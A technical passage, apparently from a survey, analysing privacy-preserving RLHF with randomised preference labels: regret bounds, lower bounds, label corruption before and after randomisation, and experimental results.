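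A developer could therefore reuse the T reports to choose among the iterates without further loss of privacy, though policies fitted to those reports will tend to look better on them than they are. Fresh validation labels avoid this bias but need their own randomisation. If the new labels come from new people, each person still has a guarantee of ε. If a user from the training rounds also provides a validation label, that person's total rises to 2ε. The developer could also pay annotators who agree to share their true labels. Those annotators would have no protection, but the users' guarantee would be unaffected.

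The theorem assumes that the learner finds the best iterate exactly, and its label count excludes the labels needed to do so. Estimating a win rate near 50% to a given accuracy takes about c(ε)² times as many randomised labels as true ones, or about 17 times as many at ε = 0.5. Returning a random iterate, which is also an option for XPO, avoids the need for these extra labels.

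## What privacy and false labels cost, compared with clean labels

PrivXPO's bound on the gap is c(ε) times XPO's, with the same C_cov and √(1/T) rate, so the learner needs about c(ε)² times as many rounds to get the same bound.

| ε | Labels flipped | c(ε): error after the same number of rounds | c(ε)²: rounds for the same error | True labels that 10,000 randomised ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
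| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20.0 | 401 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 4.08 | 16.7 | 600 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.16 | 4.7 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.7 | 5,800 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 9,300 |

For small ε, c(ε) is close to 2/ε, so halving ε roughly quadruples the number of rounds. At ε = 2, privacy requires relatively few extra rounds, but an observer who starts out 50% sure of someone's true label can become 88% sure.

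The logarithms in the bound add a little to the number of comparisons needed. In the running example, the XPO theorem guarantees a gap of 0.1 after about 440 million comparisons. With ε = 0.5, the PrivXPO theorem guarantees the same gap after about 11 billion, which is 25 times as many, rather than the 17 times it would be without the logarithms.

### Lopsided comparisons cost more

The factor c(ε)² measures how many more labels a learner needs when the two responses are of similar quality. At ε = 0.5, estimating one response's win rate against another to a given precision takes 17 times as many randomised labels as true ones if the true win rate is 50%, 45 times as many if it is 90%, and about 400 times as many if it is 99%. When the labels are true, a loss by a 99% favourite is rare and therefore informative. After randomisation, the favourite loses 38% of reported comparisons, and nearly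 all of those losses are flipped labels.

Under the sharper analysis, the bound has a factor of e^(R_max) for true labels and e^(2R_max) for randomised ones, so randomising the labels adds a factor of e^(R_max) that doesn't appear in the two theorems. If the best response beats the worst 99% of the time, this extra factor is 99, on top of c(ε)².

SE-POPO, which keeps replacing the opponent until comparisons become close, should help more with randomised labels than with true ones. Its proof needs only a bound on errors in win probability, which the private log-loss lemma provides. A private version should therefore need about c(ε)² times as many comparisons, with no factor exponential in R_max, but none of the papers on private labels discussed here derives this bound.

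### Lower bounds

Weng and colleagues call their rates near-optimal because of lower bounds for simpler problems. Estimating a single average from n randomised labels has an error of at least order c(ε)/√n, and a similar bound holds for bandits with private rewards. Alignment should be at least as hard, since the learner sees only preferences. This argument shows that neither c(ε) nor the √(1/T) rate can be improved when β is small. It doesn't show that c(ε) must multiply C_cov and log|Π|, because the two effects might add instead.

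The bandit example used earlier for XPO, in which one of K responses is better by a small amount g, shows that the factors c(ε)², C_cov and log|Π| in PrivXPO's bound do multiply. Randomisation shrinks the better response's advantage in win probability from g/4 to g/(4c(ε)), so detecting it takes on the order of c(ε)²/g² comparisons for each of the K candidates. With N such prompts, any learner needs on the order of N · K · c(ε)²/g² comparisons. Since C_cov is about K and log|Π| is N · log K, this matches PrivXPO's bound up to logarithms. The example does not test the factor e^(4R_max), because its rewards never exceed g.

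For offline learning with a fixed β, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* proves a lower bound that includes coverage. Once the number n of comparisons is large, every ε-LDP method has, on some problem, a gap of at least order

C⋆ · log N / (β · (e^ε − 1)² · n).

Here N is the size of the reward class, up to a small approximation error, and C⋆ is an upper bound on the ratio between the best policy's probability of any response and π_ref's. The proof builds a family of problems that differ in which response is better on each prompt, then shows that private labels make neighbouring problems hard to tell apart. The effects of privacy and poor coverage therefore multiply in the offline setting too. The bound tends to zero as ε grows, so it is informative only for strong privacy.

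### Private learning from a fixed dataset

Two offline methods build on χPO, a cautious variant of DPO from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. DPO uses β log u as the implicit reward, where u = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). χPO uses β(u + log u), which grows much faster once a response is far more likely under π than under π_ref. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, DPO's optimal policy writes the good response 99.6% of the time, while a policy that follows χPO's formula writes it 8.7% of the time. This caution keeps the learner from trusting rewards that have little support in the dataset, and the theorem accounts for it through a suitable choice of β.

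PrivχPO fits this implicit reward with the private likelihood loss, and *SquareχPO* fits it with a square loss. For any comparison policy π, both have a gap in plain expected reward of at most order

e^(2R_max) · (V_max/R_max) · √(C^π) · c(ε) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

C^π is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from π. It is a form of concentrability that involves only the policy the learner wants to match. The privacy factor is the same as in the online setting, and C^π replaces C_cov.

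That replacement can matter far more than privacy. In the earlier example where π_ref writes the better of two responses one time in a million, the policy that always writes it has a C^π of a million, while C_cov is at most 2. The bound for an offline learner with true labels then has a factor of a million, while the bound for an online learner with labels randomised at ε = 0.5 has a factor of about 33. But if a good policy stays close to π_ref, C^π may be 2 while a flexible class has a C_cov in the thousands. The offline bound is then much better, although β is hard to tune because the right value depends on C^π, which the learner doesn't know.

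### Logarithmic regret with private labels

With β fixed, private learners can also achieve logarithmic regret. POKL-RLHF, the online algorithm in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, fits a reward to the randomised labels by least squares. It draws one response from the policy that is optimal for this reward. The other comes from an exploration policy, which shifts probability towards responses whose rewards are still uncertain. The exploration policy's regret is at most of order

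(1/β) · d · e^(2R_max) · c(ε)² · log(NT/δ),

where d is an eluder dimension for pairs. Setting c(ε) to 1 gives a bound for true labels without the e^(1/β) of greedy learning. The paper acknowledges that computing the exploration bonus is often intractable for large reward classes.

Privacy multiplies this regret by c(ε)² and PrivXPO's regret bound by only c(ε), but in both cases it takes c(ε)² times as many labels to reach a given gap. This is because the gap falls like 1/T in the first case and like 1/√T for PrivXPO. The fast bound also takes about c(ε)² times as many rounds to become the smaller of the two, or 17 times as many at ε = 0.5.

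The paper's abstract gives the privacy factor as 1/(e^ε − 1)². For ε up to 1, this is between 4 and 14 times smaller than c(ε)², a difference that order notation hides. The ratio grows without bound as ε increases. At ε = 4, the abstract's factor is 0.00035 and c(ε)² is 1.08. The abstract's factor would imply about 3,000 times less regret from labels randomised at ε = 4 than from true ones. That can't be right, since a learner with true labels could always randomise them itself. The theorem in the body of the paper uses c(ε)², which never falls below 1.

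### False labels before and after randomisation

Random flips are harmless in the long run because the learner knows how often they happen. Other errors are less predictable, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button or someone submits false preferences to steer the model. Huber corruption, a standard assumption in robust statistics, covers both cases. Each label comes from the correct distribution with probability 1 − α and from an arbitrary unknown one with probability α.

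SquareXPO, the version of XPO that Weng and colleagues designed for this setting, chooses the policy that minimises

Σ_i (h_π − c(ε) · z_i)² + γ · Σ_i log π(ỹ_i | x_i),

where z_i is the reported label, +1 or −1, and h_π is the average label that π predicts. (The minus sign in the published pseudocode probably comes from PrivXPO, whose first sum is a likelihood to be maximised.) Randomisation divides the average label by c(ε), so multiplying each report by c(ε) restores the correct average. At ε = 0.5, the learner fits predictions between −1 and 1 to reports of 4.08 and −4.08.

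Corruption shifts the average label by at most 2α. If it happens before randomisation, the randomiser shrinks the shift and the rescaling restores it to its original size. If it happens afterwards, the rescaling multiplies the full shift by c(ε), so the bias can be as large as 2c(ε)α.

In the running example, suppose ε = 0.5, α = 0.1, every corrupted label favours the poor response, and the learner has enough labels to make sampling error negligible.

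| False labels | Average label after rescaling | Fitted win rate of the good response | How often the fitted policy writes it | Gap in J_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.462 | 73.1% | 99.6% | 0 |
| 10%, before randomisation | 0.316 | 65.8% | 87.5% | 0.03 |
| 10%, after randomisation | 0.008 | 50.4% | 1.2% | 0.53 |

In the last row, the false labels cancel almost all the information in the true ones, and the policy ends up nearly where it started. Slightly more corruption, 10.2%, would make the poor response look like the better one. If the corruption happened before randomisation, it would take 31.6%.

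People make honest mistakes while choosing, before their labels are randomised. A malicious user can skip the randomiser and send whatever label does the most damage, so this corruption counts as happening after randomisation. Stronger privacy therefore makes deliberate manipulation more effective.

For SquareXPO, the gap is at most of order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · log T · √C_cov · (c(ε) · √(log(|Π|T/δ)/T) + α)

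if corruption comes first, with c(ε)α in place of α if it comes second. The proof also allows the false distribution in each round to depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. It doesn't cover an attacker who sees the current labels and picks which ones to change, and Weng and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks of this kind as an open problem.

The original analysis of *SquareχPO* had √α in place of α offline, and √(c(ε)α) in place of c(ε)α. With 1% of labels corrupted before randomisation, the first term is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The older proof counted the whole corruption rate α toward the average squared error. Weng and colleagues note that corruption moves the average label by at most 2α, so the squared error from this shift is at most 4α². The 2025 paper had predicted this improvement. Lower bounds for private, corrupted averages and bandits show that the terms α and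 c(ε)α are unavoidable, at least without the factors that multiply them.

In the running example at T = 10,000, those factors multiply α by about 190, even with the hidden constant set to 1. The corruption term alone therefore exceeds 1 once more than about 0.5% of labels are false. It also grows slowly with T because it includes a factor of log T.

Corruption makes the exploration weight γ harder to choose. The proof's choice of γ depends on α and on whether corruption came before or after randomisation, and a learner would normally know neither. If the learner uses the γ for α = 0, the same proof bounds the corruption term only by order α² · √T, ignoring other factors. As T grows, the exploration term weakens relative to the data, but the false labels keep their influence. The offline method avoids this problem because it has no exploration term, and SquareχPO's objective doesn't involve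 α.

### A corruption term that should not vanish

Weng and colleagues also state faster rates for a large, fixed β. Their propositions for corrupted labels have the form

gap ≤ (D/(βT)) · (c(ε)² · log(|Π|/δ) + α²),

up to logarithms, where D measures coverage offline and an eluder dimension online. The corruption term α² is inside the bracket that 1/T multiplies, so it would disappear as labels accumulate. But their own lemma for the square loss puts the total squared error from corruption at Tα² over T rounds, which is α² per round. Substituting that into the argument gives

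gap ≤ (D/β) · (c(ε)² · log(|Π|/δ)/T + α²),

with c(ε)²α² at the end if corruption comes second.

The worked example confirms that the constant term is necessary. When the true reward difference is 1 and 10% of labels are false before randomisation, the reports have the same distribution as when the difference is 0.65 and every label is honest. The best policies in these two situations write the good response 99.6% and 87.5% of the time. The learner cannot distinguish the situations with any amount of data, so its gap must stay positive in at least one of them. The corrected rate is still useful, because a bias of α²/β is smaller than α whenever α is below β.

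### When people trust the learner

Local randomisation needs a lot of noise because each person has to hide their label from everyone, including the learner. In the central model, the learner needs to add noise only when it trains or releases something. The central version of *SquareχPO* computes the square loss L(π) of every policy on the true data and draws a policy with probability proportional to exp(−ε · L(π)/8). One person's record can change L by at most 4, so it has little influence on the draw.

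Under the theorem, privacy multiplies the number of comparisons needed by a factor of order 1 + 1/ε instead of c(ε)². At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that factor is 11, against 401 for local randomisation. The dependence on C^π is the same, and corruption adds √α. Nobody knows how to sample efficiently from such a distribution over language models, and the paper presents the method as a benchmark for what is statistically possible.

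*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a central method, intended for practical use, that trains only the reward model privately. The reference model then generates several responses to a new prompt, and the private reward model picks among them. This second step uses no further private data, so it causes no additional privacy loss. In the paper's bound, privacy adds a separate term to the usual statistical error, whereas local randomisation multiplies that error.

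Adding noise directly to a policy's training can make its responses worse than the reference model's. Cho and Sun's method instead chooses only from responses that the reference model wrote, and in their synthetic experiments it did worse than the reference policy much less often than earlier private methods did. With Gemma-2B-IT on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it beat those methods at every privacy level tested. But re-ranking can't find responses that the reference model almost never writes, which is the problem XPO addresses.

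### Experiments with private labels

Every language-model experiment below uses offline data, so PrivXPO and SquareXPO remain untested. In the safety experiment by Weng and colleagues, all three corrected losses had win rates near 62%. The experiment included no run on true labels, so it doesn't show how much randomising the labels for privacy lowered those rates. According to the theory, the 1,442 randomised training labels were equivalent to about 87 true ones, so training on 87 true labels would have been an informative comparison.

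The *SquareχPO* paper tested the order of corruption with the same model and the financial questions that Weng and colleagues later reused. It set ε = 0.5 and corrupted 10% of labels, always in favour of the wrong answer.

| False labels | Wrong labels in the final data | χPO with ordinary log loss | SquareχPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| before randomisation | 40.2% | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| after randomisation | 44.0% | 59.8% | 60.0% |

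The last two columns show win rates over the starting model, averaged over five seeds, and the second column follows from the procedure. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05. These must be fractions, meaning 2 to 5 percentage points, because with about 170 test prompts a single answer changes the win rate by 0.6 points. On that reading, the effect of the order is fairly clear. The paper says that SquareχPO did better than χPO in both settings, but that advantage is not clear from these results. Correcting the loss for randomisation may matter less in such a small experiment than the number of wrong labels.

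*PROPS* tries to improve the labels by combining a first model's predictions with the randomised labels, weighting each source by its estimated reliability. When the two binary labels disagree, this means using the label from the source that makes fewer mistakes, so the final error rate is the smaller of the two sources' error rates.

| ε | Error rate of randomised labels | Error rate of the first model, measured on true labels |
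|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 41.3% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 36.6% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 36.2% |

By these figures, the first model helps only at ε = 0.1. At the other settings, the rule should keep the randomised labels unchanged. But on the AlpacaEval dataset, PROPS won or tied against plain randomised response in 65% to 86% of comparisons at ε = 0.5 and in 47% to 55% at ε = 0.1. If the error rates are typical, better labels can't explain the large gains at ε = 0.5. Those gains may come from training in two stages. Counting ties in PROPS's favour also raises its score. These win rates don't measure how much performance is lost to privacy, because they compare private methods with each other.

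*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* includes a model trained on true labels. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 38,821 training comparisons from the same public dataset that Cho and Sun used. The private method fits a reward model to randomised labels and then trains a policy by reinforcement learning.

| Training | Win rate | True labels the data are worth, by c(ε)² |
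|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 53.8% | – |
| private, ε = 0.1 | 53.0% | 97 |
| private, ε = 0.5 | 55.4% | 2,300 |
| private, ε = 2 | 60.7% | 22,500 |
| DPO on true labels | 70.4% | 38,821 |

The private results improve as ε grows, as the theory predicts. At ε = 0.1, the labels gave no visible benefit over supervised fine-tuning. Randomisation probably doesn't explain most of the 10-point gap between the last two rows, since at ε = 2 it flips only 12% of labels and leaves the equivalent of more than half the clean data. The private runs also used a different training method, with 500 short rounds of reinforcement learning and responses of at most 64 tokens. Running that method on the true labels would show how much of the gap is due to privacy.
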